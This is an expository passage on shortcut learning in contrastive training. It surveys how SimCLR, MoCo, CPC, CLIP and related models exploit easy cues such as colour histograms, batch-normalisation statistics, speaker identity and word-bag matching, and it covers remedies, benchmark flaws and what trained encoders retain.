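Five years later, Chen and colleagues ran into this problem while designing SimCLR. They plotted histograms of pixel intensities for several crops of two photographs. Crops of the same photograph had similar histograms, which were enough on their own to tell the photographs apart. Networks trained with just one kind of augmentation could identify the positives almost perfectly but learned poor representations. The team conjectured that networks trained only on crops were matching colour distributions, so SimCLR also distorts colours at random.

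*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced BYOL, a method without negatives, measured how much accuracy depends on the choice of augmentations. It compared the ImageNet linear-probe accuracy of BYOL and a reimplementation of SimCLR, each trained for 300 epochs with various sets of augmentations.

| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| Full set without colour distortion | 45.7% | 63.4% |
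| Cropping only | 40.3% | 59.4% |

Adding colour distortion to cropping raised SimCLR's score to 64.2%, recovering 24 of the 28 points it had lost with cropping alone.

The benefit of colour distortion seems specific to the matching task. When Chen and colleagues increased the distortion from one-eighth of its usual strength to full strength, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Neither experiment shows directly that the networks relied on colour histograms, but that shortcut explains both results well.

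"Bootstrap Your Own Latent" argues that BYOL depends less on augmentation because its prediction task rewards keeping any information the target output contains. BYOL still lost 9 points of accuracy without colour distortion, which is consistent with the earlier finding that random bits shared by both views hurt it too.

### Batch normalisation as a signature

A network's layers can also leak the answer. Batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks such as ResNet, normalises each channel using its mean and variance over a batch. This speeds up training but makes each item's output depend slightly on the other items in the batch.

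*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) found that this dependence let its system, MoCo, "cheat". MoCo stores embeddings from earlier batches in a queue and uses them as negatives. One encoder processes the anchors, and a slowly changing copy of it processes the candidates. In the ImageNet experiments, the team split each batch of 256 images across eight GPUs, and each GPU computed its own normalisation statistics.

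Without a safeguard, both encoders on a GPU would normalise views of the same 32 images, so an anchor and its positive would have nearly the same batch statistics. The negatives come from earlier batches with different statistics, so the model can identify the positive from its batch statistics, regardless of what the image shows.

When He and colleagues trained MoCo this way, its accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9%. But the accuracy of a simple ImageNet classifier that they used to monitor the representation soon began to fall, and longer training made the overfitting worse. They published this decline as a curve without a final linear-probe accuracy, so it is hard to compare the harm with that of other shortcuts.

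They fixed this by shuffling the images among the GPUs before the second encoder processed them and restoring the order afterwards. The statistics used for an anchor and its positive then came from different sets of images, and the problem disappeared. A third kind of system, which stores an embedding of every training image, never had the problem because its positives came from earlier batches. He and colleagues word their explanation cautiously, but these comparisons support it well.

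SimCLR has the same weakness because it processes both views of an image on one device. Chen and colleagues fixed it by computing the batch normalization statistics across all devices. Every candidate then has the same signature, so the signature no longer identifies the positive. Shuffling achieves the same result by preventing the anchor and positive from sharing a signature.

Other teams met the leak in different forms:

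- *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reports that batch normalisation harmed large CPC models. The paper's hypothesis is that the statistics let the network use information from patches that it was not supposed to see. Layer normalisation, which uses only an item's own values, raised accuracy by 2%.
- In speech, *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) found that the statistics leaked information between past and future windows of a recording. This made the prediction task trivial and training unstable. The team switched to a normalisation that does not share statistics across the sequence.
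- *GraphMoco* (2023), which represents functions in compiled software as graphs, found that MoCo's shuffling did not stop the cheating. Its network merges all the graphs in a batch into one before encoding them, so the team had to shuffle them earlier, while packing the data.

*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) describes another remedy for systems where only one of two encoders receives gradients. The encoder without gradients can normalise with running averages from earlier batches instead of the current batch's statistics.

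### Token position, then document identity

In language-model training, fixing one shortcut exposed another. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) divided a model into blocks that different machines could train without sending gradients to one another, so each block needed its own objective. The usual objective is predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), but they also tried InfoNCE. Given a block's output at one point in a text, the task was to pick out the same block's output at a later point. They applied this contrastive task only to the first block of a two-block model with 125 million parameters.

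In the first design, the negatives were outputs from elsewhere in the same 4,096-token sequence as the positive, so recognising the text could not identify the positive. The team hoped this would force the block to predict what came next. However, every candidate had a different position, and a Transformer's internal states contain each token's position. The block could copy the position into its output, and the part of the network that makes the prediction then only had to add a fixed distance.

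The contrastive loss fell as low as about 0.09 nats, compared with 8.3 (ln 4,096) for random guessing among 4,096 candidates, but the first block's output lost nearly all its content. The second block depends on that output, so it could not learn to predict text. Its loss was 7.33 nats per token, equivalent to an even choice among about 1,500 tokens, whereas a model trained as a whole reached 2.77, equivalent to a choice among 16. The team stopped the run early.

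Van den Oord and colleagues had achieved some of their best speech results using only negatives from the same sequence. Moon and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoder, since the convolutional networks used for speech do not carry absolute position the way Transformers do.

The second design used negatives from the same position in other sequences. Position could not distinguish these from the positive, so an encoder that encoded only position would have a loss of at least the logarithm of the batch size, about 2.8 nats. But the negatives now came from other documents, while the positive came from the same document as the anchor. Document identity had not helped in the first design, where all the candidates shared it. Now a rough fingerprint of the document was enough to find the positive, and the block still didn't need to predict any text.

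The contrastive loss fell to about 0.5 nats, well below 2.8, so the block must have used more than position. This time the team had also trained the block to predict the next token. That prevented another collapse, but the contrastive task still did harm.

| Objective for the first block | Loss on new text (nats per token) | Excess over whole-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only, same-sequence negatives | 7.33 | 4.56 |
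| Next token and contrastive, same-position negatives | 2.925 | 0.154 |
| Next token only | 2.799 | 0.028 |
| Next two tokens | 2.788 | 0.017 |

The first two runs differ in both the negatives and the added objective, so they don't show how much the new negatives helped. The harm in the second run is clearer, because adding the contrastive task increased the loss by 0.126 nats, about 50 times the difference between two identical runs. Moon and colleagues infer from the losses that the block used document identity, which is plausible because real information about the coming text should have helped the second block.

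Choosing different negatives cannot completely remove both the document and position cues, because only the positive itself has the same document and the same position as the positive. One could instead try to hide the position from the encoder, or take negatives from very similar documents. Moon and colleagues leave designing such a scheme to future work.

### The speaker and the recording

Training a speech system involves a similar choice of negatives. If the negatives come from other speakers, a network can find the positive by recognising the speaker's voice, without learning what the speaker said. *Benchmarking Fast Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Speech Units* (2026) gives this as the reason to draw negatives from the anchor's own speaker.

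Van den Oord and colleagues had measured the effect in the original CPC experiments. When they excluded the anchor's own sequence from the negatives, a linear probe identified speech sounds with 57.3% accuracy if the negatives came from various speakers and 64.6% if they came from the same speaker. When they allowed negatives from the anchor's own sequence, the gap nearly closed, with 64.6% accuracy for various speakers and 65.5% for the same speaker. Including some negatives in the anchor speaker's voice was apparently enough to prevent the model from identifying the positive by voice alone.

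The network learned about speech sounds despite the speaker shortcut, scoring higher than the 27.6% of an untrained network. A linear probe on CPC's representations could also identify the speaker, picking the right one out of 251 with 97.4% accuracy.

How much a shortcut hurts performance also depends on the data. *Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning* (2021) trained a contrastive system to find the boundaries between speech sounds. On the Buckeye corpus of conversations, the system's score rose from 72.0 to 80.2 when the negatives came from the anchor's own utterance instead of mixed utterances. On TIMIT, a corpus of read sentences, it rose only from 86.3 to 86.7.

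In speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a claimed person, a network can learn to match recording conditions instead of speakers. The standard method takes two segments of one utterance as a positive pair, so they share a microphone, a room and background noise as well as a speaker. Lepage and Dehak (2025), in *SSPS*, measured how much this shortcut increases verification error by comparing sources of positives. They used the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers.

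SimCLR's error was 6.30% when positives came from the same utterance. Using speaker labels to choose positives from other recordings of the same person reduced the error to 1.72%, close to the 1.34% of a network trained fully with labels. Part of this gain may come from other variation between recordings, such as a speaker's mood, but the main cause is probably that the positives no longer shared recording conditions.

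The training set contains about 146,000 recordings of 5,994 people. Picking the match out of a batch of 256 takes only 8 bits of information, and identifying either the recording or the person provides more than that. The loss does not reward identifying the person over identifying the recording. It can even favour the recording, because a negative sometimes comes from another recording of the anchor's speaker.

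Such false negatives seem to matter less than the choice of positives. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) trained MoCo with a queue of 32,768 negatives, of which five or six on average would come from the anchor's speaker. Using labels to remove these lowered the error only from 8.49% to 7.92%. With the same small encoder, Lepage and Dehak lowered SimCLR's error from 9.41% to 3.93% by using labels to choose better positives.

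The usual safeguard is to add noise and artificial echo to the segments. *Self-Supervised Frameworks for Speaker Verification via Bootstrapped Positive Sampling* (2025), an extended version of the same work, argues that these changes do not reproduce the variety of real recordings. Lepage and Dehak therefore look for better positives without using labels. They first train the network as usual, then group its representations into 25,000 clusters and take each positive from a cluster next to the anchor's. They reason that the network groups segments by recording first, so neighbouring clusters often contain other recordings of the same person. This method reduced SimCLR's error from 6.30% to 2.57%.

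Another test supports the idea. With 150,000 clusters, roughly one per recording, taking positives from the anchor's own cluster lowered the small encoder's error only from 9.41% to 8.29%. Taking them from the nearest other cluster lowered it to 7.54% with 150,000 clusters and to 5.80% with 25,000.

Medical images should have a similar weakness, because two crops of one scan share the scanner's noise pattern and any marks that the hospital's software adds. This is a prediction from the mechanism, not a measured result. The damage would probably be limited. Knowing which of ten equally common scanners took an image provides only 3.3 bits, too few to match crops in a large batch, so the encoder would still have to learn something else.

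### Two sounds in one video

Sometimes the designers want the network to learn both of the competing cues. In the earlier example from *Whence the Voice?*, a video contains two sound sources. Either source can be enough to distinguish the video from others, and the trained network concentrates on one.

The paper attributes the choice of source to the network's own bias rather than to a preset property of the sound or image, such as loudness. In a second stage of training, its method uses the location of the source the network favored first to divide the frame into two parts, and the network learns to match each part with its share of the soundtrack. On a benchmark of musical duets, the method located sources more accurately than other methods trained without labels, although a method that used video-level labels scored higher on one measure.

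### What makes a cue usable

In the contrastive cases, the network could use any cue that both views of an item shared and most of the negatives lacked. A designer can therefore disable a cue by making it differ between the two views, as colour distortion, MoCo's shuffling and positives from other recordings do. Another way is to make the cue the same in the positive and the negatives, as SimCLR's shared statistics and negatives from the same speaker or position do.

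Both approaches have side effects. The network is less likely to keep a cue that the views no longer share, even if a later task needs it, such as colour for telling flowers apart. If the negatives share the cue with the positive, the network can use whatever still distinguishes them, as Moon and colleagues found with document identity.

The features designers want have to meet the same condition, so the loss cannot separate them from shortcuts. For example, a speaker's identity is a shortcut when the network should learn speech sounds, even though it is the feature needed for recognising voices.

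## Shortcuts and lost detail in image-text models

CLIP's training does not reward the image encoder for representing details that captions leave out, such as the wall colour in the dog example, and often gives little reward for details that captions include. Most captions in a random batch describe different things, so recognising the main objects is usually enough to pick the right one. The objects' number, positions, colours and interactions matter only when another caption in the batch names the same objects.

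### Why word order rarely matters

The captions "the horse eats the grass" and "the grass eats the horse" contain the same words, so a text encoder that ignores word order gives them the same embedding. If both were candidates for a photograph of a horse eating grass, they would tie, so the correct caption would get a probability of at most one half and the loss would be at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But hardly anyone writes the second caption for a photograph. The other candidates are about unrelated things, such as birthday cakes and football matches, and the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to rule those out.

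Some real captions use the same words in different arrangements, because jackets and skies can both be black or blue. If 100 of CLIP's 400 million captions used the same words as a given caption but meant something different, a random batch of 32,768 would contain one of them less than 1% of the time. Ignoring the arrangement would then add at most about 0.006 nats to the average loss. Similarly, an encoder needs to count the dogs on a sofa only if the batch includes another caption about dogs on a sofa.

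Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether models need word order to match captions to photographs. They used two standard collections of captioned photographs, with 1,000 and 5,000 test images. When they shuffled the words in every caption, most existing models were only slightly less accurate. Accuracy also fell only a little when they cut the photographs into strips or squares and shuffled the pieces.

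These experiments tested models that were already trained, so they don't directly show what training rewards. An earlier experiment that Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite gives more direct evidence. Training contrastive models on unordered words instead of captions did not significantly reduce their accuracy at classifying images.

### Bags of words and look-alike images

The same paper introduced ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases for attributes, relations and word order. In the relation task, a model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP got 63% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing. It got 62% right when the wrong caption swapped two attributes, as in "the open cat and the crouched door". BLIP, another image-text model, gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

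Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared such models to a bag of words, a representation that records which words occur but not their order. The comparison is a little too strong for CLIP, which picked the original caption over four scrambled versions 46% of the time on one collection and 59% on the other, compared with 20% for guessing.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for visual details lost in CLIP's image embeddings. It searched two large image collections for pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP's embeddings but below 0.6 in those of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. The paper calls these CLIP-blind pairs. In one pair, the visible difference was whether a dog faced left or right. People correctly answered 95.7% of simple questions about such differences.

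The paper sorted the differences into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, position and colour, and tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs of images with descriptions for each pattern. A model succeeded on a pair only if it matched both images to the correct descriptions. The original CLIP succeeded on 19% of the pairs and the best model on 39%. Larger models and more data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and the state of an object.

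The original CLIP scores low partly because the search selected pairs that a CLIP model had placed close together. The other models' results are better evidence that the weakness is common. But each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a model's score on that pattern by almost seven percentage points.

### Codes planted in images and captions

These tests show what trained models get wrong, but not whether an easier feature caused the errors. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* by adding an easy feature. Their paper also contains a theorem about images with several captions.

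The theorem starts from the fact that captions of the same image differ. One caption of their example photograph is "a couple of boats and a red car", and another is "a couple of boats and car on a street". Let S be the information that the image shares with both captions, and let C_A and C_B be what it shares with only one of them. The total information in the image v about the two captions is then

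$$I(v;c_A,c_B)=S+C_A+C_B$$

Bleeker and colleagues call an image representation task-optimal if it keeps all of this. A minimal sufficient representation for caption A keeps only S + C_A, so it leaves out the street. According to the theorem, contrastive training never produces a task-optimal representation if at least one caption has information specific to it.

The theorem assumes that training produces minimal sufficient representations. The paper takes this assumption from Wang and colleagues, although it acknowledges that InfoNCE does not explicitly enforce it. The proof shows that a representation that keeps only the information needed to match one caption does not contain all the information in two captions.

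Even a minimal encoder need not discard the street. In these experiments, each image appeared with all of its captions in every pass through the data, and the image encoder's input did not indicate which caption would come next. If some captions mention the colour of the car and others mention the street, predicting a randomly drawn caption as well as possible requires both details, so a minimal sufficient representation for that task keeps both. The image embedding cannot equal two different caption embeddings, but it can lie between them.

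The experiments do not depend on the theorem. The team gave every image a six-digit number, placed handwritten versions of the digits across the top of the photograph, and added the same digits to the end of the caption. They added the digits after augmentation so that cropping could not remove them. They also sampled new handwriting each time, so the network had to recognise the digits instead of memorising particular samples.

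The experiments used two image-text models trained with InfoNCE on Flickr30k, which has 31,000 photographs, and on MS-COCO, which has about 123,000. Each photograph has five captions. One model was CLIP, fine-tuned from its existing weights. The other was VSE++, a smaller model trained from scratch.

In the control runs, the numeric codes appeared only in the images or only in the captions, so they could not help with matching. CLIP performed as well as it did without codes, and VSE++ performed slightly worse when the captions had codes. The codes themselves therefore did little to hide the photograph or disrupt the text encoder.

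When the training images and captions both had codes, both models matched test images and captions perfectly as long as these had codes too. Without codes at test time, VSE++'s score fell to zero, and CLIP did worse than it had before fine-tuning. In further runs with shorter codes, the damage grew with the number of bits. A constant code, which carries no information, did not harm CLIP.

Giving each image a unique code takes about 15 bits for Flickr30k and 17 for MS-COCO. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, close to that many random bits made SimCLR ignore small photographs.

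Bleeker and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, latent target decoding, adds a small network that has to reconstruct the caption's meaning from its embedding. Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained language model, provides the target vector. If the embedding contains only the code, the reconstruction fails and the loss rises. They either added the reconstruction error to InfoNCE or required it to stay below a set limit. The second remedy was implicit feature modification, Robinson and colleagues' method of perturbing the features a network currently relies on.

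The next table shows results on test items without codes. The score, out of 600, is the sum of six percentages. They measure how often a correct match is among the top 1, 5 or 10 results when searching from images to captions and from captions to images. Where two numbers appear, they come from separate baseline runs for the two remedies.

| Model and data | Trained without codes | Codes, InfoNCE only | Codes, with latent target decoding | Codes, with implicit feature modification |
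|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 544 | 436, 437 | 464 | 495 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447 | 149, 159 | 223 | 236 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409 | 3 | 275 | 3 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 364 | 1 | 71 | 1 |

Random ranking would score about 3 on Flickr30k's 1,000 test images and 0.6 on MS-COCO's 5,000. VSE++ trained with codes and InfoNCE alone had therefore learned nothing measurable about matching real photographs to real captions. It had lost even what all the captions had in common, whereas the theorem predicts only the loss of details that one caption has and the other lacks. Competition from an easy feature thus explains the result better than minimal sufficiency does.

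Neither remedy fully recovered the lost score. For CLIP on Flickr30k, implicit feature modification recovered about 55% of it and latent target decoding about a quarter. On MS-COCO, each recovered about a quarter. For VSE++, implicit feature modification recovered none of the lost score, while latent target decoding recovered two-thirds on Flickr30k and a fifth on MS-COCO. Implicit feature modification may have helped only CLIP because CLIP, unlike VSE++, started with other useful features.

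Real captions, unlike those in the experiments by Bleeker and colleagues, do not end with a number that also appears in the photograph. The researchers point out that these numbers are unrelated to the content of the pairs. They also say it remains unclear how much caption-specific information ordinary training keeps.

### Reworded captions as negatives

If random batches rarely contain captions that differ only in word order, one remedy is to add them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this to train NegCLIP, a version of CLIP. For each caption, a program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. For example, "a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water" becomes "a zebra eating grass and a horse drinking water". The altered captions serve as extra negatives for every image in the batch. The team also added similar photographs, with their captions, to each batch.

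An encoder that ignores word order now has a loss of at least 0.69 nats on every image whose altered caption contains the same words as the original, not just on the rare image whose batch happens to include a rearranged caption. After fine-tuning on MS-COCO, accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on ARO's relation task, from 62% to 71% on its attribute task, and from 46% to 86% and 59% to 91% on its two word-order tasks. Accuracy on ordinary classification and retrieval did not fall substantially.

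The new task also had a shortcut, despite the apparently large gains. Swapping words by rule often produces nonsense, and a text encoder can learn to recognise nonsense without relating the words to the picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that the tests had the same flaw. They used two text-only models, one that scores plausibility and one that scores grammar, and had each choose the caption it scored higher. Without the images, these models did better than all 17 CLIP models tested on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks.

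The team built a new test of 7,512 cases, also called SugarCrepe, to remove this flaw. ChatGPT wrote fluent and sensible wrong captions, and people removed any that actually fit the image. The researchers then selected cases so that the wrong caption was the more plausible or the more grammatical one as often as the right caption was. The two text-only models scored about 50% on this test, no better than guessing.

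The SugarCrepe paper used its new test to re-evaluate training with altered captions. The next table compares accuracy on two sets of wrong captions that swap two elements, one made by the old rules and the other made for SugarCrepe.

| Model | Rule-made swaps | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.6% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary captions | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuned with swapped captions as negatives | 94.5% | 76.2% |
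| People | 100% | 99.5% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training with swapped captions raised accuracy by 26 points on the old kind of test but by only 5 on the new one. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from recognising how the wrong captions had been made. This was even clearer for a model trained with negatives containing an inserted "no" or "not". It scored 99.5% on tests with such captions, but its accuracy on swaps was almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

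Results for the 17 CLIP models fit the idea that the training task mostly requires naming objects. The largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, was 96.7% accurate when the wrong caption named a different object, but only 62.2% accurate when that caption swapped two objects that were both in the picture.

SugarCrepe has flaws too. Some of its wrong captions add an object or an attribute to the correct caption, which makes them longer. *BindCLIP* (2026) reports that the correct and wrong captions are the same length in only 35 of more than 2,700 such pairs, so a model could score well on them by choosing the shorter caption. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) also describes SugarCrepe as hackable and its successor, SugarCrepe++, as more trustworthy. The paper's method, which trains without altered captions, did worse on some SugarCrepe measures than NegCLIP or another model trained with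 them, but better than both on SugarCrepe++. One would expect this if training with altered captions partly teaches a model the quirks of the older test.

The older tests are still in use. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that its version of CLIP gained 21.9 percentage points on ARO's word-order task and an average of 8.3 on SugarCrepe. The word-order gain is hard to interpret, because *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) found that GPT-2, an old language model that cannot see the images, solves 97% to 98% of the word-order cases. GPT-2 scored only 44.4% on SugarCrepe, so the correct captions in that test are not usually the more fluent ones.

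### Details that matching does not use

A model can fail to match images with captions even when its embeddings contain the necessary information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*) tested this for binding, which means linking each attribute to the right object, using computer-generated scenes of two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, its accuracy was between 50% and 58%, close to guessing.

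The team then trained linear probes separately on each encoder's embeddings. For each kind of object, a probe predicted that object's attribute, such as the colour of the cube. The test scenes combined objects and attributes in ways that did not appear in the probes' training data. Accuracy was 95% to 99% from the image embeddings and 99% to 100% from the text embeddings.

In a control experiment, the team trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% accuracy for images and 85% for text, compared with 12% for guessing. A high score for text is therefore weaker evidence of binding than the same score for images. The accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% in crowded scenes.

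CLIP contains this information but fails at matching because its image and text encoders represent binding differently. The probes for images and for text relied on nearly unrelated directions, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.20. Training rarely requires the two encoders to represent binding the same way, for the reasons given earlier. A probe can also use a direction along which embeddings hardly vary, but such a direction has little effect on the cosine similarity between embeddings.

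This also limits what the CLIP-blind pairs can show. Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart on the unit sphere, so a linear probe might distinguish the two images.

To align the image and text encoders, Koishigarina and colleagues left both unchanged and trained a single matrix that multiplies the text embeddings, using swapped captions as negatives. On unseen combinations, accuracy in choosing the right caption rose from 50–58% to 94–97%.

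The repair was less complete on photographs. Accuracy on SugarCrepe swaps rose from 62% to 74%, almost the same as the 75% that NegCLIP reached by retraining the encoders. Either CLIP did not encode some of the bindings in real scenes, or a linear map cannot align everything that CLIP did encode. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying images of single objects.

### Current encoders

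Later models with separate image and text encoders have larger training sets and better training methods, but they still have trouble with these details. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) summarises earlier findings that counting is brittle in these models and that they handle negation unreliably. In the most controlled recent test, *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 models that, like CLIP, encode images and captions separately. Every model scored at or below chance.

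In earlier tests of this kind, the two images in a pair usually showed different scenes, and 97% of their pixels differed on average, so a model could succeed by using a difference other than the one being tested. Delisle and Perona started with 80 realistic generated scenes and changed one thing at a time, such as the colour of a tin, the number of objects or an object's position. This produced 1,776 pairs in which only 8% of pixels differed on average. One author checked every pair, and they discarded 22% of the attempted edits.

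Each pair has two images and two captions, which give four similarities. A model passes only if both correct combinations score higher than both incorrect ones. A model that assigned similarities at random would pass one time in six (16.7%).

A model can detect an edit and still score below chance. Suppose the image with a red tin has a similarity of 0.300 with "a red metal tin" and 0.280 with "a blue metal tin", while the edited image has 0.290 and 0.285. Making the tin blue lowered the similarity with the red caption and raised it with the blue one, so the encoder registered the edit. The model still fails, because both images are closer to the red caption. A model that missed the edit completely would give each caption the same similarity with both images, so it would never pass and would score zero rather than chance. A model that scores near chance may therefore have weak but correct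 sensitivity to the edit.

Weak sensitivity is still a failure when searching a large collection of images, because the search ranks images by these similarities. Models that process an image together with a question can examine each case in more detail, but they are too slow to compare every query with every stored image. Delisle and Perona tested such models separately and did not compare them directly with the encoders.

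### Backgrounds that come with objects

The background of an image can help a model match the image to its caption even if no caption mentions the background. Suppose half the captions in a collection say "cow" and half say "camel", and 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels in the desert. The background then provides 0.53 of the 1 bit of information needed to tell the two captions apart. Once an encoder can recognise the animals reliably, the background adds no further information, but it may be easier to learn than the animals, and it helps whenever the animal is hard to make out.

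Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, analyse how an image's background affects CLIP's predictions. They divide an image embedding into a part for the object, a part for the background, a part for the combination of the two, and a remainder. The similarity between the image and a caption is then the sum of the four parts' contributions. The background's contribution supports the right answer when the object and background are a familiar combination, but it can support the wrong answer when they are not. Suppose the object part favours "cow" over "camel" by 0.03, a desert background favours "camel" by 0.05, and the other two parts favour neither. CLIP then calls a cow in the desert a camel.

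They also argue that InfoNCE strengthens such links because pairs of objects and scenes that often occur together contribute more to the gradient, which raises the similarity between an image's background and the name of the object that usually appears with it. The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The separation into parts is also incomplete, because an average over photographs of cows includes the grass that appears in most of them.

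The measurements agree with the analysis. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds against different backgrounds, several CLIP models were much less accurate for the worst combination of bird and background than for the best. Images containing only a background also received high scores for objects that were not there.

Peng and colleagues improved accuracy without retraining the model. They estimated the background's contribution, subtracted it, and combined the remaining object part with other backgrounds. Classifiers trained with labels also learn to rely on backgrounds, so this weakness is not specific to contrastive training.

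Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied a more general preference for simple features in CLIP. They separated images into coarse content, such as broad areas of light and colour, and fine content, such as sharp edges and texture. They measured how strongly each affected a model's output and used the ratio of the two effects to quantify simplicity bias. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.59 for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 3.18 with a vision transformer.

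Chang and colleagues varied the bias by replacing the activation functions in the ResNet-50 with smoother ones. When the model had a stronger preference for coarse content, its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two shifted versions of it rose from 90.7% to 92.1%, but its accuracy on images deliberately altered to cause errors fell from 41% to 27%. A preference for simple features can therefore help or hurt, depending on the task. They suggest that contrastive training on large datasets strengthens the preference in deeper models, but they call this speculation and did not compare contrastive training with other objectives.

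## How much information trained encoders keep in practice

An encoder may keep details that its contrastive loss does not reward, because the loss does not necessarily penalise them either, and it acts directly only on the embedding, not on the encoder's earlier layers. CLIP hardly uses the link between an object and its colour when matching images of simple scenes with captions, yet that link could be recovered from its embeddings with linear probes. How much an encoder keeps therefore has to be measured, and the result depends on how "keep" is defined.

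### Three meanings of "keep"

A fact about the input is present in principle if the encoder's output determines it, so that someone with unlimited precision and computing power could work it out. It is recoverable if a decoder trained on a realistic number of examples can reconstruct it. It is linearly readable if a linear probe can predict it. Each condition is stricter than the one before.

For example, suppose an encoder turns each photograph into two numbers, p and q. Each is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The wall in the photograph is blue when p and q are equal and red when they differ, so the two numbers contain the full 1 bit of information about the wall's colour. But on a graph, the blue walls lie at two opposite corners of a square and the red walls at the other two, so no straight line separates them. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy gives each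 colour a probability of one half. A decoder that can multiply is always right, because pq is 1 for blue and −1 for red.

Suppose another encoder outputs a single number, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the dog's breed, plus a billionth if the wall is blue. In principle, the output contains the wall colour. But 16-bit floating-point numbers of this size are about 0.001 or more apart, so storing the output in that format erases the wall colour and keeps the breed.

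Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the reader's abilities into the definition of information. If 𝒱 is the set of decoders that the reader can use, the usable information in a representation R about a variable Y is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f(Y)]-\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f(Y\mid R)]$$

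Usable information is how much the best achievable cross-entropy falls when the decoder is given R. In the example with p and q, it is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for decoders that can multiply. If the network's next layer computes pq, the usable information for linear probes rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information stays the same. Processing can therefore increase usable information, even though it can never increase mutual information.

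Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Those who want to know how easy the information is to extract use linear probes, while those who want to know how much is there use probes as complex as necessary. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) suggests instead that a probe should resemble the component that will use the representation.

Keeping information in principle is a weak condition, which a network can meet before training starts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that Transformer language models turn different texts into different internal vectors, a property that is established at initialisation and preserved by training. Billions of tests on six models found no collisions. These models learn by predicting text rather than by contrastive matching, but the result shows that a network can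 keep all the information in its input without help from its objective. The text may still be hard to recover, because, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out, the theorem guarantees a single correct answer but computing it efficiently is difficult.

### Before and after the projection head

The SimCLR paper directly tests what the projection head removes. Chen and colleagues added rotation, noise and an edge filter to the usual augmentations, each in a separate training run. They then trained small nonlinear networks to predict which change an image had undergone, using either the representation before the head or the output after it.

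| What the decoder had to identify | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (four angles) | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Noise or no noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Edge filter or no filter | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

In this test the head's output had 2,048 numbers, as many as the representation, so its size does not explain the loss of the rotation. The decoders were nonlinear, so the rotation had not merely become harder to read linearly, though a more powerful decoder might still find a trace of it. The last row is an exception. Training removed colour from some views at random, which should discourage the embedding from encoding the change, but a decoder could still detect it almost perfectly from the head's output.

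The head can absorb the invariance because the loss compares only embeddings. If two views of a photograph have different rotations, an embedding that encodes rotation makes the positive pair less similar. Training therefore favours removing the rotation somewhere before the loss, and the head is early enough. The gradient makes this explicit for a linear head, which computes the embedding z = Wh from the representation h (ignoring the scaling to length one):

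$$\nabla_h\,\ell=W^\top\nabla_z\,\ell$$

If the linear head W maps a direction n to zero (Wn = 0), the gradient of the loss along n, (Wn)·∇_zℓ, is also zero. An encoder can therefore store the rotation along n without changing the loss, and the loss gives no direct gradient to remove it.

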